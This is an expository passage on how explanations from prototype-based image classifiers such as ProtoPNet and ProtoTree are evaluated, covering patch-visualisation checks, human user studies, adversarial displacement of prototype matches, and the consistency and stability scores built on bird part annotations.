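The picture of a prototype does depend on the model, because the software draws it from the similarity map, but it can still mark the wrong pixels. *Sanity checks for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) compared the usual method, which enlarges the map, with Prototype Relevance Propagation (PRP), which traces a similarity score back through the layers to the pixels. The researchers blacked out up to 2% of each image, starting with the pixels that a method ranked highest, and measured what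 fraction of the similarity score remained. Blacking out the pixels that a good method ranks highest should lower the score.

For ProtoTree's prototypes on CUB, an average of 0.98 of the score remained with the usual method, 0.99 with randomly chosen pixels and 0.78 with PRP. The usual method was thus hardly better than chance at locating what the network had responded to. The difference was much smaller for ProtoPNet, probably because its photographs were cropped to the bird, so the usual method was less likely to miss it.

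The method used to draw prototype patches changes what a person would conclude about the model. With the usual method, 35.4% of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to show background, which Xu-Darme and colleagues defined as less than 5% of the patch overlapping the bird. With PRP, the figure was 0.5%. Someone who rejected the model because a third of its prototypes seemed to show branches would have been judging the drawing method, not the model. People can therefore learn about the network from a patch only after someone has checked, without relying on appearance, that the patch marks the right pixels.

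### What happened when people used the explanations

HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations) contained the first human studies of ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Kim and colleagues recruited 950 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, for 19 studies of 50 each. Each study paired one explanation method with one task. They also tested GradCAM and BagNet. BagNet has built-in heatmaps and adds up the evidence from small regions of a picture.

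In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with one prediction and its explanation, and said how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues removed the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations rather than on what they knew about birds.

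They also simplified the prototype explanations, because people in pilot studies found them overwhelming. For ProtoPNet, participants saw the pairs of prototypes and matching regions without the scores and weights. For ProtoTree, they saw the network's path down the tree and made only the last two decisions themselves, which led to one of four species. The table gives the results on CUB in per cent, and its last column covers photographs that the network had classified correctly, where guessing would give 25%.

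| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct prediction picked out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

Participants believed more than half of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions. They believed its correct ones more often, so the explanations gave a little information about whether the network was right. Suppose a network is right on 79% of photographs and a user reacts as these participants did. If ProtoPNet's explanation convinces the user, the chance that the prediction is right rises to about 84%. With ProtoTree's figures, it rises to 80%.

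Kim and colleagues attribute the trust in wrong predictions to confirmation bias. The agreement task can't fully establish this because it had no comparison group without explanations. The task didn't show class names, so such a group would have had nothing to judge. Some people tend to agree with any questionnaire item, and without a comparison group, this tendency can't be separated from the effect of the explanations.

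The distinction task largely avoids the problem, since a participant can't agree with four competing predictions at once. ProtoPNet's explanations clearly helped, with 54.5% correct answers. Participants varied a lot, so the uncertainty is about eight points in either direction, but even the lower end is far above chance. ProtoTree's 33.8% is only slightly better than guessing. Participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple practice tree, so the low score wasn't due to misunderstanding decision trees.

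GradCAM did best on this task, although it is a post-hoc method and the other three models have built-in interpretability. The comparison is rough, because each method had its own interface and some explanations were much longer than others, but it doesn't support the idea that people can use built-in explanations better. GradCAM's advantage disappeared when the network was wrong. Participants then found the correct class only 26.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing, so a user who wants to correct the network's mistakes would get almost no help.

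Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the region it matched. For ProtoTree, their ratings had almost no correlation with the network's similarity scores (0.06). Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation for ProtoPNet either, but that evidence is weaker. The coefficients were −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, where a negative number would mean agreement. Together with their p-values, they suggest a sample of only about ten points, which could easily miss a real correlation.

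Kim and colleagues computed three automatic scores for how well GradCAM's heatmaps are localised on the object. Participants' confidence in a prediction had almost no correlation with these scores. This supports the argument for involving people, because a researcher could have learned little from the scores alone about how people would react. But a heatmap that covers the background may be faithful to what the network used, and people may still reject it, just as it may score poorly. The result therefore doesn't show that people are better than the scores at judging what the network used.

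At the end, participants stated how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. On average, they required 6.2 percentage points more for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, 8.2 for medium-risk uses such as a grocery checkout, and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. ProtoPNet loses 3.1 percentage points of accuracy with ResNet-34, well below all three averages.

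The 6.2 to 10.9 points measure how much people want explanations, not how useful the explanations are. The same participants had just used the explanations with mediocre results, so they apparently want them even if they don't help much. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.7 before the task and 3.8 after it, then lowered the rating to 3.5 when they saw their scores.

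### Objections to HIVE and a second set of experiments

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, argue that HIVE's design is flawed for prototype networks. HIVE covered only two such networks, on one dataset. It relied on fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people interpret differently. It displayed prototypes as rectangles, which can cover much more than the region the prototype responds to. It used the true species to measure prototype quality, though nobody had established that participants could tell 200 species apart. It also hid the similarity scores and sorted the prototypes by class, so participants didn't follow the same process as the network.

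The objection about ratings applies to the agreement task and the similarity ratings, but hardly to the distinction task, where participants chose one of four options. Hiding the scores is a significant departure from what ProtoPNet computes, but if the scores are shown, participants may compare numbers and ignore the pictures.

As the objection about the true species suggests, the distinction task has an important limit. It measures whether explanations help people find the right answer, which matters a great deal to a user, but it doesn't measure faithfulness. Suppose a network mistakes one sparrow for another because their wings look almost the same. A perfectly faithful explanation would show two very similar wings, and it would convince most people. Their failure to spot the error wouldn't mean that the explanation described the network badly.

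Davoodi and colleagues ran three experiments, also on Mechanical Turk. They trained six prototype networks with the same backbone on CUB, on photographs of cars and on seven groups of cats and dogs from ImageNet. The six included Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes consist of pieces that can shift relative to one another, and SPARROW, which is trained to make its prototypes distinct and narrow in scope. The researchers outlined the area where a prototype's heatmap exceeded 70% instead of drawing a rectangle. They required participants to pass a qualification test without a mistake and used hidden check questions to catch careless answers.

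In the first experiment, participants saw two prototypes at a time and chose the better one. In a second version, they could also answer "both" or "none". The second experiment used the same format for pairs, each made up of a prototype and the region it matched in a new picture, and participants judged whether the prototype and the region showed the same thing. In the third, participants saw the ten most active prototypes for a picture, with their relative scores and with numbers in place of class names, and guessed which class the network had chosen. Davoodi and colleagues left ProtoTree out of the third experiment because it doesn't add up scores. The table gives the percentages, using the versions with "both" and "none" for the first two experiments.

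| Model | Prototype acceptable | Prototype resembles matched region | Network's class guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.50 | 40.41 | 96.01 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.26 | 35.03 | 89.92 |
| SPARROW | 51.79 | 36.74 | 85.40 |
| ProtoTree | 89.56 | 34.97 | – |
| TesNet | 95.18 | 42.98 | 92.86 |
| ProtoPool | 61.11 | 31.71 | 48.77 |

The first column consists of ratings. Participants were instructed to prefer patches that contain relevant parts of the subject "and only such regions/parts", and to imagine someone pointing to the patch and saying that this part makes the picture a bird. A prototype that shows background would therefore get a low rating even if it were faithful. TesNet's 95.18% means that its prototypes nearly always look like reasonable evidence, whether or not the network uses it. The outlines are fairer than rectangles, but they still come from the heatmap, so they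 don't remove the problem that Xu-Darme and colleagues found in enlarged similarity maps.

No network reaches 43% in the second column. Participants usually didn't see the resemblance that the explanation depends on, even though Davoodi and colleagues had picked the most important prototypes for each picture. A prototype can look good on its own and still match regions that people find unlike it. ProtoTree, for example, drops from 89.56% in the first column to 34.97% in the second.

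Davoodi and colleagues suggest that prototypes can look unlike the regions they match because training a network to classify only requires a picture to be closer to the prototype of the right class than to those of other classes. The picture and the prototype don't have to be close in absolute terms. In an extreme case, they trained TesNet on the cat and dog images with just one prototype per class. It reached about 88% accuracy, although the prototypes had very little resemblance to the regions they matched.

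ProtoPNet's score of 96.01% in the third column shows that people can follow the final sum, which is the part of a prototype network that is readable by design, but not that they understood why a patch received its score. The task was easy to solve without looking at any bird. If seven of the ten prototypes carry the number 14 and have high scores, the answer is almost certainly 14, and the instructions told participants that the network goes by how similar and how frequent the prototypes are.

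Davoodi and colleagues also used only pictures for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's decision. For ProtoPool on CUB, ten prototypes reproduced only 12% of decisions, and 100 of its 202 prototypes reproduced 39%. The filter is reasonable for testing whether people can read a complete explanation, but it excludes the pictures for which a short explanation would mislead them. ProtoPool still did badly, because each of its prototypes can belong to several classes.

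In both HIVE and the later experiments, people often didn't see the similarity that the network computes, even though the studies differed in participants' training, how they displayed prototypes and what they asked. This makes it the best-supported result of the human studies. It also fits Hoffmann and colleagues' doubts about whether people and networks rate patches as similar for the same reasons. The results seem to conflict on whether people can use the explanations, since participants' accuracy with ProtoPNet was 54.5% in HIVE and 96.01% in the later study. But these results can both be true, because participants in HIVE had to find the correct species from pictures without scores, while those in the later study had to find the network's choice from numbered and scored prototypes.

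### User studies in 2026

Recent papers more often include a user study, though many of these studies consist of ratings. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced AMP (Adaptive Manifold Prototypes), a prototype network that keeps each class's prototypes at right angles to one another and drops unnecessary ones. The evidence for its explanations includes hand-picked examples from the bird and car datasets and a study in which 50 participants rated whether the highlighted parts were distinct, whether they were enough evidence to recognise the object, and whether the explanation was free of clutter. AMP did better than ProtoPNet and TesNet.

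AMP typically uses three prototypes for a bird and four for a car, compared with ProtoPNet's ten per class, so people understandably find its explanations less cluttered. Shorter explanations help readers, but participants can count the parts and see whether they overlap without knowing anything about the network. Their ratings would be just as high if the patches marked the wrong pixels. Jia and colleagues rely on automatic scores to assess faithfulness.

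*PiPS* (Adamczyk, Zapala and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding prototypes in an already trained segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel of a picture. The method doesn't change the network's predictions. The paper includes hand-picked examples and ratings from 26 people with no special background. On a scale of 1 to 5, their average ratings were 3.15 for the similarity between prototype and picture, 3.56 for whether the prototypes in a row shared one visual idea, and 3.60 for whether the prototype's feature was visible in the picture.

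Adamczyk and colleagues compared these averages with 3, which they treated as neutral, and found all three significantly higher. But on the similarity question, 3 stood for "partially similar", so an average of 3.15 means that people found the prototypes a little more than partially similar to the picture. That is a weak result for a method whose explanations depend on resemblance. Participants rated only PiPS on these questions, so we can't tell from the ratings whether another method would have done better. They conclude that their experiments and user studies confirm the "fidelity, clarity, and human-understandability" of the explanations. The ratings can support the claims about clarity and understandability, but fidelity needs other evidence. The guarantee that PiPS leaves the predictions unchanged isn't enough, because it doesn't establish that a patch shows what the network responded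 to.

Some recent studies do include a question with a right answer. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) explains already trained classifiers with prototype pictures from an image generator, and its evaluation includes such a question alongside hand-picked examples and ratings. Participants saw two explanations of the same photograph, one built from the classes the network had found most likely and one from random classes, and chose the one that fitted better. On ImageNet, 73% of the answers were right, compared with 57% and 59% for two earlier methods. The generated pictures clearly carry information about the class, but a participant could answer correctly by matching a picture of a tortoise to a photograph of a tortoise, whichever features the network had used to recognise it. In *DisParQ* (2026), participants rated consistency and also had to find the region of a new picture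 in which the model locates a given prototype, a task closer to the network's own matching.

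## Whether prototypes stay in place when the image is perturbed

If a prototype shows a bird's head, people expect the network to find it on the heads of other birds of the same species. They also expect it to stay there when a photograph is changed too slightly to notice. A computer can check both expectations on thousands of photographs, which makes the results easier to reproduce than human ratings. In 2021, Hoffmann and colleagues tested the second expectation by trying to make it fail. Huang and colleagues then turned both into scores, which papers on prototype networks still report.

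### Why the network and the person have to agree

Hoffmann and colleagues start from the requirement that a ProtoPNet give two image patches a high similarity score if and only if the patches look similar to a person. They derive this from the point, described in the first section, that a matching pair of patches informs people only if the network scores the patches as similar for the same reasons that people see them as similar. They add that an explanation has to be credible, because even one that users understand easily has no value if it doesn't match the model's internal reasoning.

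The "if and only if" can fail in two ways. The network may give a high score to patches that look nothing alike, which makes the explanation seem absurd. It may also give very different scores to patches that people can't tell apart, so nobody can see what made the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues found both failures, the second with JPEG-compressed images.

Two people can agree that two wings look alike although one is thinking of the stripes and the other of the colour. A network could likewise match people's judgements of similarity on every pair of patches and still rely on different features. Disagreement is therefore evidence against an explanation, but agreement doesn't prove that people understand it. Requiring agreement on every pair is also very strict, because people don't always agree with one another about what looks similar. In practice, it matters more how often the agreement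 fails and how much the image must be perturbed to make it fail.

### Moving a bird's head to its stomach

For their main experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on CUB with ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and VGG-19 backbones. They took a test photograph that the network classified correctly, chose a prototype that matched it in a sensible place, and searched for noise that would move the match elsewhere.

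Let x be the photograph, δ the noise, and g(x) the prototype's similarity map. S is the set of cells where the prototype matches best, such as those over the head, and T is the set of cells where the researchers want it to match, such as those over the stomach. They looked for the δ that maximises

(average of g(x + δ) over T) − (average of g(x + δ) over S)

with no value in δ larger than 8/255 in either direction. The first average rewards noise that makes the stomach resemble the prototype, and the second rewards noise that makes the head resemble it less. A digital photograph stores each pixel's red, green and blue as numbers from 0 to 255, so the limit lets each number change by at most 8, or about 3% of the range.

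Hoffmann and colleagues searched for the noise using 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, the software calculates how every pixel value affects the objective, moves each value by 2/255 in the direction that helps, and trims any total change that exceeds the limit. The researchers added noise only to the patches that mattered for the similarity scores.

In one example, a prototype of a bird's head first matched the head of a bird of the same species. After noise was added to the photograph, the prototype matched the bird's stomach, with an even higher score. The original and noisy photographs look the same to a person. The network still classified all the noisy photographs correctly, so a user would see the right species with a nonsensical reason.

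The predicted class can stay the same when a prototype's best match moves, because ProtoPNet uses only the highest score in each similarity map, wherever it occurs. In the four-cell example from the first section, the red-crown prototype contributes 3.04 from the top-left cell. Suppose noise lowers that cell's score to 1 and raises the bottom-right cell's score to 3.04. If the wing prototype's best match stays the same, neither species' total changes, but the explanation now highlights the opposite corner of the picture.

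Hoffmann and colleagues tested such an attack on 200 correctly classified test photographs. For each photograph, they tried to move each of the five prototypes with the highest similarity scores to a different patch. They counted the attack as a success if the new patch scored higher than the old one for at least one of the five prototypes. The attack succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and on 93.0% with ResNet-34.

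These rates count a photograph as a success if at least one of five tries moves a prototype to a different patch. The new patch doesn't have to show a different body part, such as the stomach instead of the head. It can be a neighbouring patch that may still show part of the head. If the five tries were independent, a success rate of 41% per prototype would be enough to produce 93% per photograph. Still, for nearly every photograph, someone could change an important part of the explanation without visibly changing the picture.

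A defender of ProtoPNet could reply that adversarial noise fools almost every deep network. When Hoffmann and colleagues used noise of the same size to change the predicted class, the accuracy of both networks fell to zero, and they concede that their result with adversarial noise isn't very surprising. They also don't dispute that prototype explanations are useful in general. Training on adversarial images made the prototypes harder to move but greatly reduced accuracy. The experiment refutes the idea that the network's measure of similarity matches people's, but it doesn't show how often explanations go wrong on unaltered photographs.

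### Two scores based on annotated body parts

Huang and colleagues wanted a measure that covers every prototype in a network and includes ordinary differences between photographs as well as noise. They used CUB's part annotations, which mark the position of each visible body part with a point. For a prototype p and a picture x, the procedure is:

1. Enlarge the similarity map to the size of the picture and find its highest point.
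2. Centre a box of 72 by 72 pixels on that point.
3. Record which annotated parts lie inside the box, as a vector o(p, x) with a 1 for each part inside and a 0 for each part outside.

The box covers about a tenth of a 224-by-224-pixel picture. It replaces the rectangle that ProtoPNet normally draws, whose size varies from picture to picture.

The consistency score measures whether a prototype lands on the same part in different pictures of its class. Average the vectors over all test pictures of that class:

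a(p) = average of o(p, x) over the test pictures x of p's class

Each entry of a(p) is the share of pictures in which the box covers a particular part. A prototype counts as consistent if its largest entry is at least 0.8. For a network with M prototypes,

consistency score = (number of prototypes with max a(p) ≥ 0.8) / M

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a prototype for the yellow-billed cuckoo has a largest entry of 0.97 because it matches the head almost every time. Another prototype for the same species sometimes matches the wing, sometimes the belly and sometimes the feet, so its largest entry is far below the threshold.

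The stability score compares each picture x with a noisy copy, x + ξ:

stability of p = share of test pictures of p's class with o(p, x) = o(p, x + ξ)

stability score = average stability over all M prototypes

Huang and colleagues use two types of noise. For every network, they draw random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. They generate adversarial noise with PGD to disrupt the prototypes' similarity maps. The main results use random noise, and they report that adversarial noise gives consistent results.

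### A worked example

Suppose a species has five test pictures, and the dataset marks only four parts, in the order beak, crown, wing, tail. A prototype that is supposed to show the crown gives these invented vectors:

| Picture | Before noise | After noise | Same vector? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | yes |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | yes |
| 3 | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | no |
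| 4 | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) | no |
| 5 | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | yes |

For consistency, only the vectors before the noise matter. The box covers the beak in two pictures of five and the crown in four of five, so

a(p) = (0.4, 0.8, 0, 0)

The largest entry is 0.8, which just meets the threshold, so the prototype counts as consistent. If this were the network's only prototype, the consistency score would be 100%, but it would have been 0% had the box missed the crown in one more picture.

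The vector stays the same in three of the five pictures, so the stability score is 60%. In picture 4, the prototype jumps from the crown to the wing. In picture 3, it stays on the crown, but the box shifts slightly and no longer covers the beak. The formula requires the whole vector to match, so the small shift lowers the score as much as the jump does.

Picture 5 has the opposite problem. The box lies on a branch before and after the noise, so both vectors are all zeros and the formula counts the prototype as stable. Suppose the network also had a second prototype that always matched the background. That prototype could never be consistent, so the network's consistency score would drop to 50%. But the prototype would be 100% stable, which would raise the network's stability score from 60% to 80%. A network can therefore improve its stability score by matching things that aren't part of the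 bird.

### What the scores first revealed

Huang and colleagues applied both scores to five existing prototype networks and their own, each with five backbones. The table gives the lowest and highest results on CUB, in per cent.

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0–21.5 | 19.8–28.9 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1–31.6 | 53.8–60.4 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4–48.5 | 55.3–62.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9–61.4 | 53.5–64.7 |
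| TesNet | 46.8–63.1 | 58.2–67.5 |
| Huang and colleagues' network | 56.5–72.0 | 63.5–72.1 |

At ProtoPNet's best consistency score, 31.6%, more than two thirds of its prototypes don't reliably land on any one body part, even within a single species. With ResNet-34, the score is 15.1%, or about 300 consistent prototypes out of 2,000. This is a serious problem for the idea that each prototype stands for a part.

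The stability scores show that the matched parts can change even without a targeted attack like Hoffmann and colleagues'. With ResNet-34, random noise changed the set of parts under ProtoPNet's box in 46% of cases. Some of these changes are probably small shifts like the one in picture 3. Others may come from near ties. If a prototype scores 1.10 in one cell and 1.09 in a distant one, a tiny disturbance can move the match to the second cell while hardly changing the prototype's contribution to the class. The formula gives such a weak match the same weight as a strong one.

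Huang and colleagues suggest that the scores are poor because the deep layers of the backbone lose spatial information and because classes compete with each other. A chipping sparrow's wing looks almost the same as a field sparrow's, but ProtoPNet trains a chipping-sparrow prototype to respond to the first and not the second. This pushes the prototype away from the wing, even if it would otherwise represent that part.

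Their own network addresses both causes. It lets each prototype count only towards its own class, and it trains the deep layers to preserve the pattern of similarities between locations found in the shallow layers. With ResNet-34, the first change raised consistency from 52.9% to 67.5%, and the second raised it to 70.6%. However, most of the improvement over the original ProtoPNet, which scored 15.1%, came from simpler revisions that had already brought consistency to 52.9%. These were a different similarity function, a penalty that keeps the prototypes of a class at right angles to one another, and new training settings. They also found that networks with higher scores were generally more accurate.

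### Where recent networks stand

*OPAL*, from August 2026, includes one of the latest comparisons. The OPAL network doesn't learn its prototypes. It reserves five output channels for each class in advance and makes all the channels compete at every location, so that two prototypes can't both respond strongly to the same spot. These are some of the results on CUB, in per cent:

| Network | Consistency | Stability |
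|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 28.3 | 56.7 |
| ProtoPool | 35.7 | 58.4 |
| PIP-Net | 49.8 | 89.7 |
| LucidPPN | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| OPAL | 50.5 | 75.9 |

OPAL comes second on both scores. Without the competition between channels and the rule that each channel uses only its best location, its consistency falls to 40.3% and its stability to 65.1%, while its accuracy drops by only 0.6 points. So these two parts seem to keep the prototypes in place.

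The comparison with other networks is weaker evidence. The figures for ProtoPNet and ProtoPool come from Huang and colleagues, who used ResNet-152, whereas OPAL uses a newer backbone, ConvNeXt-Tiny. The comparison also leaves out Huang and colleagues' own 2023 network, which reached 62.1% consistency and 70.8% stability with ResNet-152. OPAL is more stable than that network but less consistent.

The two networks with the best scores in the table were trained in ways that favour those scores. LucidPPN, a network that separates colour from shape, learns with masks of object parts from another model, which push its prototypes directly towards parts. PIP-Net trains on altered views of the same patch, which comes close to what the stability score measures. Their results are still valid, since a network that has learned to keep its prototypes on body parts does have prototypes that stay there.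 But a high score is less informative about a network's other qualities if training has aimed at something very similar.

Prototypes taken from an ordinary classifier after training can be more stable than those built into an interpretable network. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports gains over earlier prototype networks of 3.8 to 9.4 points in consistency and 11 to 23.7 points in stability, each on four backbones.

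*Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) uses vision transformer backbones, which divide a picture into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. Zhu and colleagues form their prototypes by clustering the patches of each class and averaging each cluster. With five prototypes per class and the DINOv2 ViT-B backbone, their network reached 66.4% consistency and 83.0% stability, the best combination among the networks they compared.

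With the same backbone and three prototypes per class, ProtoPNet had a consistency score of 0.77%, or about five of its 600 prototypes. Yet its stability score was 68.4%, higher than with any of the backbones Huang and colleagues used. This may be because, as in the worked example, a prototype that covers no annotated part before or after the noise counts as stable. In Zhu and colleagues' examples, ProtoPNet's strongest matches with this backbone are mostly scattered across the background.

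An even clearer case is their own network after they removed the rules that keep the clusters balanced. It classified only 9.25% of the pictures correctly and had a consistency score of 4.09%, but its stability score was 75.5%, about the same as OPAL's. The stability score therefore means little unless the consistency score is reported with it.

The number of prototypes also affects these scores. With DINOv2 ViT-B, increasing it from three to five per class raised TesNet's consistency from 36.3% to 58.6%. With an older transformer backbone, the same change lowered ProtoPNet's stability from 63.9% to 46.3%. These differences are larger than many of the improvements that papers report, so a comparison is hard to interpret unless the networks have the same backbone and number of prototypes.

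### The box, the threshold and the noise

The scores also depend on choices in their formulas. In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) criticize the 72-pixel box and the 0.8 threshold as arbitrary.

A larger box can raise the consistency score but never lower it, because every part inside the smaller box is also inside the larger one. If the box covered the whole picture, any prototype would count as consistent as long as some body part was visible in 80% of its pictures. Stability changes less predictably, since it would be 100% both with a box that covers the whole picture and with a box so small that it never contains an annotated point.

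The network's structure doesn't determine which size is right. Carmichael and colleagues calculated the receptive field, the area of the picture that can influence one cell's vector, for the usual backbones. In most of them it covers the entire picture, and the smallest average, for VGG-19, is about 70%. The box therefore marks where the best match lies on the grid, and the pixels that produced the match may lie well outside it.

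The threshold of 0.8 turns a gradual difference into a yes or no. CUB has about 29 test pictures per species, so a prototype that covers the same part in 24 of them passes and one that covers it in 23 fails. Carmichael and colleagues propose a soft score, which averages each prototype's largest entry of a(p) without a threshold. The two scores can rank networks differently. If every prototype in one network has a largest entry of 0.79, its consistency score is 0% and its soft score is 0.79. If half the prototypes in another network reach 0.80 and the rest cover no part of the bird, its consistency score is 50% and its soft score is 0.40.

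Most of the soft scores that Carmichael and colleagues computed were between 0.6 and 0.8, just below the threshold. ProtoPNet's low consistency scores may therefore reflect many prototypes that land on the same part most of the time but miss the threshold. This is still a defect if users believe that a prototype always means "head", but a milder one than landing on parts at random.

The list of parts also affects the result. CUB labels left and right wings, legs and eyes separately. If half the birds face left and half face right, a prototype that always finds the visible wing could have a largest entry as low as 0.5, and it would fail. Carmichael and colleagues merge left and right, so the same prototype gets 1.0 and passes. They also don't penalise a network for missing a part that has been cropped out. Both choices are sensible, but they make the results hard to compare with scores from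 the original version.

The noise level matters just as much for stability. How large a standard deviation of 0.2 is depends on the scale of the pixel values. If they run from 0 to 1, a typical change is 51 levels out of 255, which anyone would notice. If the software adds the noise after the rescaling normally required by networks pretrained on ImageNet, a typical change is about 11 levels. Both are more than the 8 levels that Hoffmann and colleagues allowed, but random noise usually does less damage than adversarial noise of the same size, because its effects on different pixels largely cancel out. A stability score under random noise therefore can't rule out a much smaller change that would move the prototype.

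### What part annotations can and can't capture

Both scores require every test picture to have its parts labelled, and few datasets have such labels. Most published scores are for the 200 bird species in CUB. The experiments in *OPAL* cover five collections of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers, but only CUB, the bird collection, has part labels. Huang and colleagues also tested their network on PartImageNet, which labels the parts of many kinds of objects, and *Tell me why* (2025) adapts both scores to FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with five parts (beak, eye, foot, tail and wing).

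Even on CUB, the annotations cover only the birds. Carmichael and colleagues point out that models also learn prototypes for oceans, tree branches and human hands, which can help to identify a species. If a prototype responds to the branch under a perching bird, its box will often include the bird's legs, so it can wrongly count as a consistent and stable "leg" prototype. A prototype that responds to open water far from the bird will count as inconsistent, even if it responds to water every time.

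The scores also don't penalize repetition. If all ten prototypes of a class fall on the same wing in every picture, the network gets full marks for consistency even though the prototypes are redundant. Lin and Wright (2026), in *Diverse by Design*, describe a class in which six of the ten ProtoPNet prototypes show nearly identical wing patterns. They propose two other scores, which also rely on CUB's parts. Coverage combines the share of prototypes that overlap some body part with the share of body parts that some prototype overlaps. Diversity falls when prototypes are concentrated on the same few parts or the same pixels.

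ProtoPNet gets 0.443 for coverage and 0.152 for diversity, on scales from 0 to 1. Lin and Wright's network, which they trained to avoid the background, gets 0.596 and 0.427. Unlike the stability score, coverage penalises prototypes that miss the bird. But neither new score involves perturbing the image, and both depend on another chosen threshold, which is that a prototype must overlap at least 20% of a part's area to count as covering it.

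The need for annotations is a particular problem outside bird identification. Hoffmann and colleagues consider misplaced prototypes much more dangerous in medical images than in bird photographs, because most people can tell a bird's stomach from its head, but flaws in the explanation of a scan are much harder to spot. To compute either of Huang and colleagues' scores for a medical network, experts would first have to decide which parts of a scan are relevant and then mark them in every test image.

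## Whether a stable explanation is a correct one

Even with every body part perfectly annotated, the stability score would only measure whether a prototype stays on the same parts. Researchers report it as evidence that the explanation is good, and that takes a longer argument:

1. The perturbation is so small that the original and perturbed pictures are the same for all practical purposes.
2. The model therefore reasons about both pictures in the same way.
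3. A correct explanation describes the model's reasoning, so it should be the same for both pictures.
4. The explanation is the same for both pictures.
5. Therefore, the explanation is correct.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true, because incorrect explanations may also stay the same. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high gives the same wrong weight twice. The reverse argument is stronger. If the first three premises hold and the explanation changes, at least one of the two explanations is wrong. But the second premise can be false, and then a correct explanation may have to change.

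### An explanation that never changes

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined separate measures for stability and correctness. They apply to explanations that give each input feature an importance score. If Φ(x) is the list of scores for input x, then

max-sensitivity = largest distance between Φ(x) and Φ(y), for any y within a chosen radius of x

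infidelity = average of (I · Φ(x) − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²

Here I is a perturbation drawn at random from a distribution the researcher chooses. I · Φ(x) is the change in output that the explanation predicts, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual change. Low values are good on both measures.

A perfect stability score can't distinguish a correct explanation from an incorrect one. Suppose a model computes f = 3x₁ and ignores x₂. One explanation gives the scores (3, 0) for every input, and another gives (1, 1). Neither ever changes, so both have a max-sensitivity of zero. Lowering x₁ by 1 reduces the output by 3, and lowering x₂ by 1 leaves it unchanged. The first explanation predicts both results, so its infidelity is zero. The second predicts a fall of 1 each time, so its squared errors are 4 and 1, and its infidelity is their mean, 2.5.

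Yeh and colleagues point out that the explanation with the lowest possible sensitivity is always a trivial constant. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) uses the same example to argue that stability and correctness are different properties. A nearly constant explanation could easily be mistaken for a good one. On photographs cropped to the bird, for example, a heat map that always marked the centre would be perfectly stable and would nearly always cover some of the bird.

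### Prototypes that stay on the background

Huang and colleagues' stability score has a similar weakness. The formula treats two empty lists of parts as equal, so a prototype that always lands on the background gets 100% for stability, although it can never count as consistent.

If a share b of a network's prototypes behave like this, and the others have an average stability of s, then

stability score = b + (1 − b) × s

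ProtoPNet's stability score with ResNet-34 is about 54%. Replacing a quarter of its prototypes with ones that always land on the background would raise the score to about 65%, within the range of Huang and colleagues' own, much better network.

The box could even move from a branch on the left to a patch of sky on the right and still get a perfect score. Leaving out the pictures in which both lists are empty would fix this, but the score still wouldn't measure correctness. A box on open water may accurately describe a network that recognises gulls by the water, or the software may have drawn it in the wrong place.

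### When the model's reasoning changes

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) make the best-known case for stability in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They argue that an explanation is valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant nearby. People may also want to use an explanation to predict what the model will do with similar inputs, which works only if the explanation holds for those inputs too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability by searching the neighbourhood of an input for the largest ratio of change in the explanation to change in the input.

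In one example, a network recognised a photograph of a bull mastiff with a probability of 0.7308. A perturbed version that looked almost identical got 0.7307, but the two saliency maps were very different. The nearly equal probabilities suggest, but don't prove, that the network reached both results in the same way.

If a model outputs the larger of two numbers, its output for the input (1.00, 0.99) is 1.00 and comes entirely from the first number. For (0.99, 1.00), the output is still 1.00 but comes entirely from the second. A correct explanation has to switch from one number to the other, although the input hardly changed and the output didn't change at all.

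ProtoPNet does the same thing when it takes the largest of 49 similarity scores. When Hoffmann and colleagues' noise moved a prototype's match from a bird's head to its stomach, the network's best match really was at the stomach, so the new explanation was correct. The experiment exposed a fault in the network's measure of similarity, which differs from a person's. If the software had kept the box on the head, the explanation would have been more stable but incorrect.

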